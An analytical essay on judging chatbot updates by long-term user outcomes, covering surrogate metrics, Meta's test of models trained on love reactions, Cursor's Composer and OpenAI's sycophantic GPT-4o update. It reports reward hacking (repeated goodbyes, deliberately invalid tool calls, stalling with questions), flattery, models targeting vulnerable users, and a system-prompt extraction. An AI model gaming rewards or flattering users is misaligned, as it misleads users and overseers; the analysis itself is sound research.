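Their method makes better use of the data by combining many such comparisons. For instance, people who joined on day 0 and day 7 differ by a week of exposure, as do those who joined on day 3 and day 10. The method averages all available pairs, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations, its 95% confidence intervals for learning had an average width of 0.38, compared with 0.76 for Google's method.

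Sadeghi and colleagues use difference-in-differences, which needs no extra groups. They take the change in the new version's arm since its first day and subtract the change in the old version's arm over the same period. They have applied this to many experiments at Microsoft. However, the method treats any change in the gap between the arms as learning. If a warmer model appeals more to students, and students return in September, the result will look as if users are growing to like it. The method's intervals were also wider in Simionato and colleagues' simulations, at 1.08.

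Both papers come from settings with short experiments. Simionato and colleagues fit a smooth curve to at most 14 days of data and extend it. That suits a novelty effect, which fades gradually, but no curve fitted to the first two weeks of the invented example would predict the departures that begin after week 6.

### When the company replaces the model before the test ends

All of these designs need the new model to stay in place for months. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) note in *Measuring Long-Term Treatment Effects* that rapid development makes long-term effects hard to measure for online products in general. The problem is acute for chatbots. Meta typically measured its chat models over one week, and xAI's silent rollout of Grok 4.1 lasted two weeks. In the invented example, a company that replaced its model every eight weeks would see the first departures just as it retired the model that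 had caused them.

Google's findings about ads also stay useful for longer than findings about a particular chat model. Adding ads to a results page is much the same change after a search engine update, so a three-month study can inform decisions for years. A new chat model may differ from its predecessor in training data, reward signals and tone all at once. By the time a company learns that its spring model drove people away, it may not be able to tell whether its autumn model will do the same.

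The company also can't simply keep a holdout group on the old model for a year. Running an extra model uses expensive computing capacity, and the old model becomes less capable than newer ones. If people in the holdout group leave because their assistant is worse at writing code, the comparison will make the newer models look good even if they flatter more.

A company can still learn from a test that a new release cuts short. If both arms move to the same successor on the same day, and the company has kept a record of who was in which arm, it can keep comparing the two groups for months (a post-period) to see whether people who had the more flattering model leave sooner or complain more. This is still a true experiment because the original assignment was random, but it measures only the lasting effect of a short exposure.

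The company could also test a training method instead of a single model. For several generations, it would train one version of each model with users' reactions in the reward and one without, and keep each user in the same arm throughout. Both versions would improve in ability at about the same pace, and the difference between them would build up over a year or more. The company would have to train, check and run two versions of every model, and it would learn about approval signals in general rather than about any one release.

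## Predicting long-term effects from early measurements

A company that replaces its chat model every few months can't wait half a year to learn whether users stay with a new model, but it can try to predict this from the first two weeks of a test. Statisticians call an early measurement used this way a surrogate. In medicine, researchers may judge a cancer drug by tumor size because survival takes years to measure. Hearts, return visits and repeated questions could all be surrogates for six-month retention.

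### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe how to combine several early measures into one prediction. A chatbot company would use the method like this:

1. It collects past records of users for whom it knows both the early behavior and the later outcome.
2. It fits a model that predicts the later outcome from the early behavior.
3. It runs a new test for two weeks and uses the model to predict each user's later outcome.
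4. It subtracts the old arm's average prediction from the new arm's.

The prediction in step 2 is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the later outcome, S is the set of early measures, X is what the company knew about the user before the test, and E is an average over the past records. If the index is linear, step 4 amounts to multiplying the new model's effect on each early measure by that measure's coefficient and adding the results.

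The answer equals the true long-term effect under three conditions. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of", | means "among users with the same", and W is the user's arm.

- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X, where 0 and 1 mark what would happen to the user with the old and the new model. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: Y ⊥ W | S, X. The new model may affect retention only through the early measures. If two similar users left the same hearts and came back equally often, knowing which model each one had must not help to predict who will stay.
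- Comparability: Y ⊥ P | S, X, where P records whether a user comes from the past records or the new test. The same early behavior must predict the same later outcome in both.

The company can't check surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets, because the past records contain no users of the new model and the new test contains no later outcomes.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California job program for welfare recipients whose long-term results were already known. In a randomized trial in Riverside, the program had raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's later results and built an index using data from three other places. With six quarters of data, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was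 too high because the early gains faded. The index was much less accurate with only one quarter of data, when it predicted a gain of 1.1 points.

### A direct effect that the index misses

Suppose that approval, measured as the share of users who leave at least one heart in the first two weeks, is the only surrogate. A new model's effect on retention then has two parts:

effect on retention = b × (effect on approval) + g

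Each extra point of approval raises retention by b points. The direct effect, g, is how much the model changes retention by other routes, such as giving advice that later turns out badly. Surrogacy requires g to be zero.

Suppose b is 0.25, and two different updates each raise approval from 10% to 12%:

| Update | Effect on approval | Predicted effect on retention | Direct effect g | True effect on retention |
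|---|---|---|---|---|
| More useful answers | +2 points | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| More flattering answers | +2 points | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The index can't distinguish between them. In a product with 100 million users, it would predict that the flattering update keeps an extra 500,000 people, when the update loses 500,000.

A larger test would not help, because the error isn't due to chance. With 154,000 users per arm and b treated as known, the 95% confidence interval for the predicted effect is +0.44 to +0.56. Measuring retention directly would give an interval about six times as wide, but centered on the true effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same concern from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants noted that surrogate indices often have much narrower intervals than direct measurements,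 and that these intervals don't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

Athey and colleagues also calculate how wrong a direct effect could make the prediction. If g is between −c and c, the true effect in this example is within about c of the prediction. So a prediction of +0.5 guarantees a gain only if the company assumes that the direct effect is above −0.5, and two weeks of data on hearts don't support that assumption.

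### The surrogate paradox

The flattering update is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heart rhythms, which were associated with cardiac death. In later trials, the drug was associated with a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

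*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele, who studied the paradox, proposed for spotting a misleading surrogate. They apply to hearts as follows:

- Could the treatment have a harmful direct effect? Bad advice that users like would have one.
- Could something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome? People who find the assistant useful at work may leave more hearts and also stay longer. Getting them to leave more hearts would not make them stay, so the true b would be smaller than the past records suggest.
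- Could the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Suppose that 80% of users will stay or leave whatever they think of the replies, and the new model raises approval among them by 3 points. Among the other 20%, each point of approval is worth half a point of retention, but they dislike the new style and their approval falls by 2 points. Overall approval rises by 2 points and retention falls by 0.2, without any direct effect.

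Statisticians have worked out conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives one set, which requires that among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who got the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't. A chatbot company would have to show that, among users who left the same number of hearts, those with the new model stay at least as often as those with the old one, which it can't do until it has measured retention.

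### Correlation across users and across experiments

A company's claim that hearts predict retention could mean that users who leave more hearts stay longer (a user-level correlation) or that past changes that raised hearts also raised retention (an effect-level correlation). The difference matters for any such claim, including Meta's finding that hearts correlate with retention.

The user-level and effect-level correlations can have opposite signs. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clicks and purchases. People who click more also tend to buy more, but a change that makes links more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the effect-level correlation, because it needs to know what happens to retention when a product change raises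 hearts. Statistically adjusting user-level data is a poor substitute. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which a range of such methods often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Unfortunately, the effect-level correlation is hard to measure because a company never observes true effects, only estimates with chance errors. It usually estimates the effects on hearts and on retention from the same users, so the errors are related. If one arm happens to get more enthusiasts, it will show both more hearts and higher retention. Even in a series of tests in which both arms got the same model, the two estimated "effects" would be correlated. In general:

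observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

The last term reflects the user-level correlation, and it shrinks as each test gets more users. Adding more tests of the same size doesn't reduce it.

This error can hide a negative relationship. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) simulates tests in which the true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome have a correlation of 0.2, while the chance errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The observed correlation would be about 0.53. If the true correlation were −0.2, the observed one would still be about +0.40. The simulation exaggerates the problem, but in the paper's real tests from a recommender system at Google, the errors in many candidate proxies had a correlation of around 0.6 with the errors in the long-term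 outcome.

Even in very large tests, errors shared by the short-term and long-term estimates bias the slope between them. Bibaut and colleagues plotted the estimated effects on a short-term and a long-term metric for 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the shared error removed about 63% of the bias. A company can also randomly split each test's users into halves and measure the effect on hearts in one half and on retention in the other, which makes the errors independent.

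Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, questions whether subtracting the shared error always improves decisions. The study covers 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando. In simulations based on these data, ranking the candidates without correction put 82% of pairs in the right order. A mild correction that left the shared error in place raised this to 85%, but the most aggressive correction reduced it to 64%. The shared error helped because metrics that correlated strongly with the long-term outcome among customers also tended to have effects that moved with it.

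This result is a good reason to check one's own data before correcting a ranking, but it gives little support for using hearts. It comes from one retailer and concerns which candidate is best, not whether a particular candidate points in the right direction. Provenzano also says that if user-level and effect-level relationships run in opposite directions across metrics, as the clickbait example suggests, removing the shared error is right for ranking too.

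### Tests of early predictions at Netflix and Google

The best-known check of a surrogate index on real product tests comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 1,098 test arms from experiments with personalization algorithms. They predicted each arm's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data, then compared the prediction with the measured effect.

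The early prediction and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the arms a company would have launched based on the prediction, 79% had a significant positive effect at 63 days and none had a significant harmful effect. The prediction correctly identified 65% of all the arms with a significant positive effect at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are therefore probably the better choice. By their estimate, a company would need to run about 53% more tests to find as many improvements, but the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many.

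The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have matched the measured 63-day result about 79% of the time. The surrogate was also part of the outcome. If the outcome is average daily viewing over 63 days, the first 14 days are 22% of the days averaged. The study supports using early retention to predict later retention, but it includes no approval signals, so it can't show that hearts would be as good a predictor.

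Sigerson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants found this kind of surrogate hard to outperform. Most also thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run.

When the long-term outcome is too noisy in a short test, companies look for proxies that past experiments support. Tripuraneni and colleagues rate a proxy by the correlation between its estimated effect and the true long-term effect:

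quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, "noise" is the variance of the chance error in the estimated effect on the proxy, and "signal" is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across past tests. A small test may do better with a more sensitive metric even if it is less relevant, while a large test can use a noisier metric that follows the long-term outcome more closely.

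Researchers used 307 past tests to combine three metrics into one proxy, then evaluated it on tests they had not used for fitting. The proxy had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. Under their statistical model, a proxy with a quality of 0.30 has the same sign as the true long-term effect only about 60% of the time. Many of the disagreements would involve effects too small to matter, but a company should not treat such a proxy as a substitute for the long-term outcome.

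Netflix has used past tests in a similar way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix compared launch rules on 123 past tests, adopted a new combined metric, and then computed it for 257 tests. Netflix chose the 123 tests to resemble those it would later use the metric for. Tripuraneni and colleagues likewise assume that a new test comes from the same population as the past ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

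### When the company trains on the surrogate

A model trained on an approval signal may violate that assumption. Most past updates might have received more hearts because they gave better answers, so hearts and retention rose together. But training that rewards hearts reinforces anything that produces them, including flattery.

Suppose each point of approval gained through usefulness raises retention by 0.25 points, while each point gained through flattery lowers it by 0.75. If earlier updates got 90% of their approval gains from usefulness and 10% from flattery, retention rose by an average of 0.15 points per point of approval. The company would see a positive relationship in its past tests and have no warning of a problem. It then trains a model on hearts and gains two points of approval, half through usefulness and half through flattery. Retention falls by half a point. With these numbers,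 retention falls whenever more than a quarter of the approval gain comes from flattery.

One workshop participant raised a similar problem, "metric gaming". Suppose that engagement on day 7 predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would then stop predicting day-60 engagement. Version 12 of Meta's chat model also fits the argument, since the preference model gave it a very high score but people used it less. However, that score was a prediction of annotators' choices, not a count of real hearts.

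One good objection to the argument is that companies have trained chat models on human preferences for years, so their past tests probably already include some variation in flattery. The break should therefore be largest when a company starts to train on an approval signal or gives it much more weight. Another good objection is that the argument doesn't show whether the prediction will be too high or too low. If flattery makes people stay, g is positive and the index underestimates retention, even though users are no better off.

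The general finding that reversals are rare is another reason for doubt, but the exceptions look a lot like approval-seeking. Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to signals of content quality. Facebook removed some quality terms, including those for clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had risen above that of a holdout group by three months. A company that judged either change by its first few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

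One response is to use more surrogates. Athey and colleagues discuss an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative ads. The index fails when the company switches to clickbait, but adding time spent on the seller's website should reduce the error, because people who click on clickbait don't stay. A chatbot company could add early retention, repeated questions and the accuracy of a graded sample of replies. If flattering answers are less accurate, and inaccurate answers drive people away, these surrogates would capture part of what was previously a direct effect.

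This works only for harm that produces early signs. A two-week measure can't show that the tax office will reject a deduction in six months. The company should keep some of the surrogates out of training, since optimizing all of them could break their relationship with retention in the same way. Large indices are also harder to use. Workshop participants generally preferred simple surrogates, because decision-makers lose trust in a number when nobody can explain why it changed.

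The company can check the index more reliably by running some tests long enough to compare the prediction with the outcome. In the flattering update, the index predicted +0.5 points and retention changed by −0.5, so the company can estimate g at −1.0. With 154,000 users per arm, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a point, and would almost certainly detect this one. A single long test can therefore reveal a large prediction error, but learning a new index takes many more. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components.

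The long tests have to include models trained on approval signals. Participants generally agreed that an index works well only among experiments of the same kind, so a dozen long tests of menu changes would help little in predicting the effects of flattery. Companies also tend to stop tests with obviously bad results early, which leaves few long records of changes that did harm. They are less likely to stop a test of an approval-trained model, because its early results look good. But the company will learn about the harm only after the long test ends, and by then it may already have released the model to everyone.

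## Meta's test of a chatbot trained on love reactions

In 2025, Meta published a live test of two chat models trained to earn hearts, which it calls love reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han and colleagues, describes the test, which was part of an effort to shape an assistant by its users' preferences instead of those of paid annotators. Both models received more hearts than a baseline trained without that goal, but scored lower on helpfulness and said goodbye more often.

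### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's assistant leave a heart on about one message in 1,000. Meta assembled a million conversations, 10% of which had a heart, to train a reward model that predicts hearts. Han and colleagues read some of the messages that had earned hearts and typically found an encouraging tone, a happy end to the conversation, or a factual answer that seemed correct.

The reward model predicts hearts well. On 5,000 later conversations, it scored a random positive example above a random negative one 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier chat models on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those models had produced in live tests. Ten models are a small sample, but even the bottom of the 95% interval is about 0.80. This correlation is across models rather than users, so it bears on what happens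 to hearts when the company changes the model.

The test doesn't show that love reactions are worth increasing. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues expected training on it to improve only tone or style.

They then trained three versions of the chat model by reinforcement learning. In all three, the reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, as predicted by other reward models. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed.

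| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for that change | n/a | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of replies unchanged but turn the 16% fall into one of about 2%. If the scale works like that of the preference model behind Meta's AI characters, the baseline's lead of 0.25 points over the aggressive model means that its reply would beat the aggressive model's about 56% of the time. Its lead of 0.07 over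 the moderate model would mean about 52%, compared with 50% if the two were equally helpful.

Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable when the amount of optimization is fixed. Adding almost any third objective, such as a preference for short sentences, might therefore have lowered the helpfulness score, so the drop doesn't prove that love reactions and helpfulness conflict. A fourth version trained on an irrelevant objective would have shown how much of the drop was due to love reactions.

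### The change in tone

The heart-trained models wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks. Their replies were about as long as before (1% longer for the moderate model and 2% shorter for the aggressive one), so they didn't get hearts by writing more. In one comparison, the baseline replied to a user's thanks with "No worries, take care!", while the reply with a higher predicted chance of a heart included "May you have a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity."

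Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship, the uses most associated with hearts in the training data. Some of the extra hearts may reflect real comfort. Han and colleagues measured tone but not agreement with false claims, so their results don't show whether the models became more sycophantic. The goodbyes are a clearer case of approval-seeking, because they raised predicted approval where they helped no one.

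### Why the models learned to say "bye"

Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. Suppose the assistant helps someone rescue a sauce over six messages. She thanks it, it replies "You're welcome, bye!", and she leaves a heart on that message because she is grateful for the help. In the training data, the heart counts as a reaction to the goodbye.

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. The reward model learned this association, and reinforcement learning then made goodbyes more common, even when the conversation wasn't ending. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting thanked the user for a nice chat and wished them a wonderful day. When sent several messages of gibberish in a row, the aggressive model answered each one with a new goodbye. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward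 without achieving what it was supposed to measure.

Both models trained on love reactions also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. Some of those questions are filler that few users will miss, such as "How can I help you further?" But when one user was having a bad day, the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

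Han and colleagues recognize that a single reaction doesn't reveal which part of a conversation the user liked. When annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, the earlier conversation is identical for both and can't explain the choice. To see how much is lost without such pairs, the researchers discarded one reply from each pair in a public dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at ranking replies fell by only 3%. This probably understates the problem with love reactions, because the labels still came from people who had compared two replies, whereas a user may give a love reaction to a goodbye because of help given five messages earlier.

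The goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts, although they are the most visible change. Replies with a "bye" increased from 0.72% to 2.8% of the total. If every extra one earned hearts at twice the average rate, hearts would rise by only about 2%. The rest has to come from something else, such as the more cheerful tone or a change in how much people wrote.

According to Han and colleagues, only the aggressive model showed visible reward hacking, since the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes over and over. That judgment seems too lenient, because the moderate model's goodbyes nearly tripled.

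### Problems with the live comparison

The comparison used a million prompts per arm, which produced about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate model and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent, which puts the moderate model's gain 2.1 standard errors above zero. A design effect of 1.5 would reduce that to 1.7, and any design effect above about 1.17 would make the gain no longer significant at the 5% level. The aggressive model's gain would stay significant up to a design effect of about 9.

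Counting hearts per prompt causes another problem, which a better standard error can't fix. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that a live test compares models on different prompts, because each reply influences what the user asks next. The measured difference is the sum of two effects:

difference = (effect on the same prompts) + (effect of attracting different prompts)

In Li's invented example, one model writes routine emails so well that users trust it with difficult ones. It does at least as well as its rival on both kinds of email, but its success rate over two rounds is lower, 81% against 87%, because it gets more of the difficult requests. A model can also raise its average by steering people toward requests it handles well.

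Meta's models could have gained in a similar way. If early goodbyes cut the average conversation from 10 messages to 7.8, hearts per message would rise by 28% even if people left the same number of hearts. The comparison, which uses a million prompts from each arm, can't rule this out.

The breakdown by use has the same weakness, because a warmer model may have drawn some users into companionship conversations, where love reactions are common.

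### Hearts and retention

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose heart ratio was 10 points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying. This correlation is across users, so it doesn't show how training a model to earn hearts would affect retention. A model trained this way could still drive users away by giving unhelpful answers or saying goodbye too early.

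Even if the correlation between heart ratio and retention were entirely causal, the aggressive model's extra hearts would barely raise retention. If the heart ratio is the share of messages with a heart, a 10-point difference is the difference between leaving a heart on every tenth message and never leaving one. The aggressive model raised the average by only 0.028 points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. With retention at 60%, the correlation implies a gain of about 0.005 points, or five people in 100,000. A company would need about 1.5 billion users per arm to detect it. Most of any effect that training on hearts has on retention will probably come from something other than users leaving more hearts.

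Neither the main results nor the appendices report retention for each arm. Han and colleagues suggest that the reward hacking may improve users' short-term preference "at the benefit of long-term user engagement", presumably meaning "at the expense of", but they don't test this. They list retention and trust among the signals to explore in future. In Meta's test, approval rose while an offline proxy for usefulness fell, and the long-term effect on users is unknown.

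Meta could have looked for that outcome by checking which assigned users were still active a month later, but this would have revealed only a large effect. If each user sent 20 prompts, the million prompts in each arm came from 50,000 people, enough to detect a fall in retention of about 0.9 percentage points.

### Later attempts to train on users' reactions

Han and colleagues fixed the problem by trying several weights and avoiding the highest. They also propose rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores high on helpfulness. Under the weighted sum they used, a reply can make up for being less helpful by earning more predicted hearts. The stricter rule should keep the model from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello. It could still reward flattery if the helpfulness model also gives the flattery a high score.

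Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's AI characters, found the same bias in thumbs-up reactions, which users tended to leave amid the thanks and good wishes at the end of a chat. They describe three other faults:

- Users skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained to predict it favors long answers over questions.
- The share of positive reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model can therefore predict a reaction by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
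- The reward model relies too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reinforcement learning reward, so Meta used them only to help select training examples. They also found that correcting the reward model may not be enough. When they removed all emojis from the text the reward model scored, the chat model's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages. The aggressive model's strings of goodbyes may have grown in the same way after the first goodbye appeared in the conversation.

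Other researchers have tried to learn from what users write next. *WildReward* (2026) treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of approval. It therefore rewards replies that keep a conversation going, whereas Meta's training on love reactions rewarded replies that ended it. The paper also warns that people often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, so a negative reaction isn't always evidence of a bad reply.

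Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, training on them improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) attributes much of this apparent weakness to the evaluations. In its experiments, models that saw a user's feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often than models that didn't, but language models acting as judges often preferred the uncorrected answer. If Meta's helpfulness model has a similar bias, the fall in its scores may overstate how much helpfulness users lost. However, a love reaction doesn't identify what to fix, as written feedback can.

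*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), with co-authors from Meta, also trains on users' written feedback together with their past conversations, and reports clear improvements over strong baselines. The training used a fixed set of conversations, and its authors expect major gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, already trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the measure of how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of usefulness than a love reaction, because programmers usually remove code that doesn't work.

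Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This was the opposite of the problem at Meta, where the reward had taught models to ask too few questions. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

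Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done and will object when it fails. That is plausible for programming but less so for companionship, where a user may enjoy a reply that harms her. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulations that a model trained on user feedback can learn to recognize the few people who reward harmful behavior and behave that way only with them. Simulated users can't show how often this would happen in a real product, but it could easily go unnoticed in an average over a million prompts.

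## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Meta reported how many hearts its models earned, but not whether users came back. OpenAI employees say that in tests of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, users preferred the new model's answers and returned to it more often. OpenAI still began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it to everyone.

OpenAI described the update in a short post at the time of the rollback and a longer one on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. OpenAI's account and the *Times* account differ on points that affect what can be learned from the test.

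### A new reward for thumbs-up

Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o from the start. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes how OpenAI trained the model. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on this method were hardly better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's evaluations. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, it did far better than expected. Some staff warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

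OpenAI didn't always know why users preferred an update. According to its *Model Release Notes*, users in experiments tended to prefer an update it released in August 2024, but OpenAI couldn't yet describe exactly how the replies had changed.

The April 2025 update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

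An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a main score and a predicted thumbs-up score, where *w* is the weight on thumbs:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. Let w be the share of the reward that comes from thumbs, with the rest coming from the main signal. At w = 0, the frank reply earns the higher reward. The two replies tie at w = 0.2. Above that, training pushes the model toward flattery, even though the frank reply still scores higher on the main signal.

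Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.15, the frank reply still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.715. If another change adds a second signal that favors flattery equally and has the same weight, the main signal's weight drops to 0.7 and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.73 to 0.68. OpenAI often tests minor adjustments independently before combining them, and it said that each change in this update had looked beneficial individually.

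The *Times* gives a more definite cause, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the model and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI called its own explanation an "early assessment" and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI could test this by training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the replies, but neither of its posts reports such a comparison.

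It is also unclear whether using thumbs ratings in training was new. After reading OpenAI's longer post, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. But OpenAI's first post had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps the ratings had already influenced training, and the April update made them a separate reward.

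### The live test and the testers' doubts

According to the *Times*, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They gave these to some users in an A/B test. The standout was a version that staff called HH, which would replace GG, the version released in late March.

| | OpenAI's posts | Employees' accounts in the *Times* |
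|---|---|---|
| Result of the A/B test | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off; some were more concerned about its tone and style | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations |
| Sycophancy before release | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | Staff created a Slack channel to discuss it |
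| Version restored afterward | An earlier one with "more balanced" behavior | GG, which was also sycophantic |

OpenAI's and the *Times*'s accounts of what testers reported are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's statement covers only what testers explicitly flagged during hands-on testing, so it could be true even if staff discussed sycophancy in Slack without recording it in a formal review. But someone who read only OpenAI's post would conclude that nobody had identified the problem in this model, while three employees told the *Times* that their colleagues had.

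According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The claim about daily return comes from four employees. OpenAI says its A/B tests track patterns of use, but it didn't publish that result for this model. The claim is plausible because the share of people returning daily or weekly had by then become an important measure at the company. Neither account gives the number of test users, the length of the test or the size of either effect.

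OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' reactions. It launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and later called this the wrong decision.

### From release to rollback

The public part of the case lasted less than a week:

- **April 24–25 (Thursday and Friday).** OpenAI rolled out the update to all users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that he also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise, and promised a fix.
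- **April 26–27 (the weekend).** Users posted examples of absurd praise. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- **April 28 (Monday).** OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
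- **April 29 (Tuesday).** Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day.

Changing the system prompt was a quick remedy because OpenAI could do it without retraining the model. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change. The earlier version included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed whether removing this line was part of the fix. A new prompt could only partly correct the flattery, because the model had learned it in training. OpenAI later wrote in its GPT-5 system card that system prompts have less effect on a model's replies than changes in training do.

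The rollback removed HH but may have left much of the sycophancy. Altman complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the model sycophantic. The *Times* reports that OpenAI didn't want to roll back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. These updates changed the model's personality and abilities together, so the company couldn't reverse the personality changes without losing those gains.

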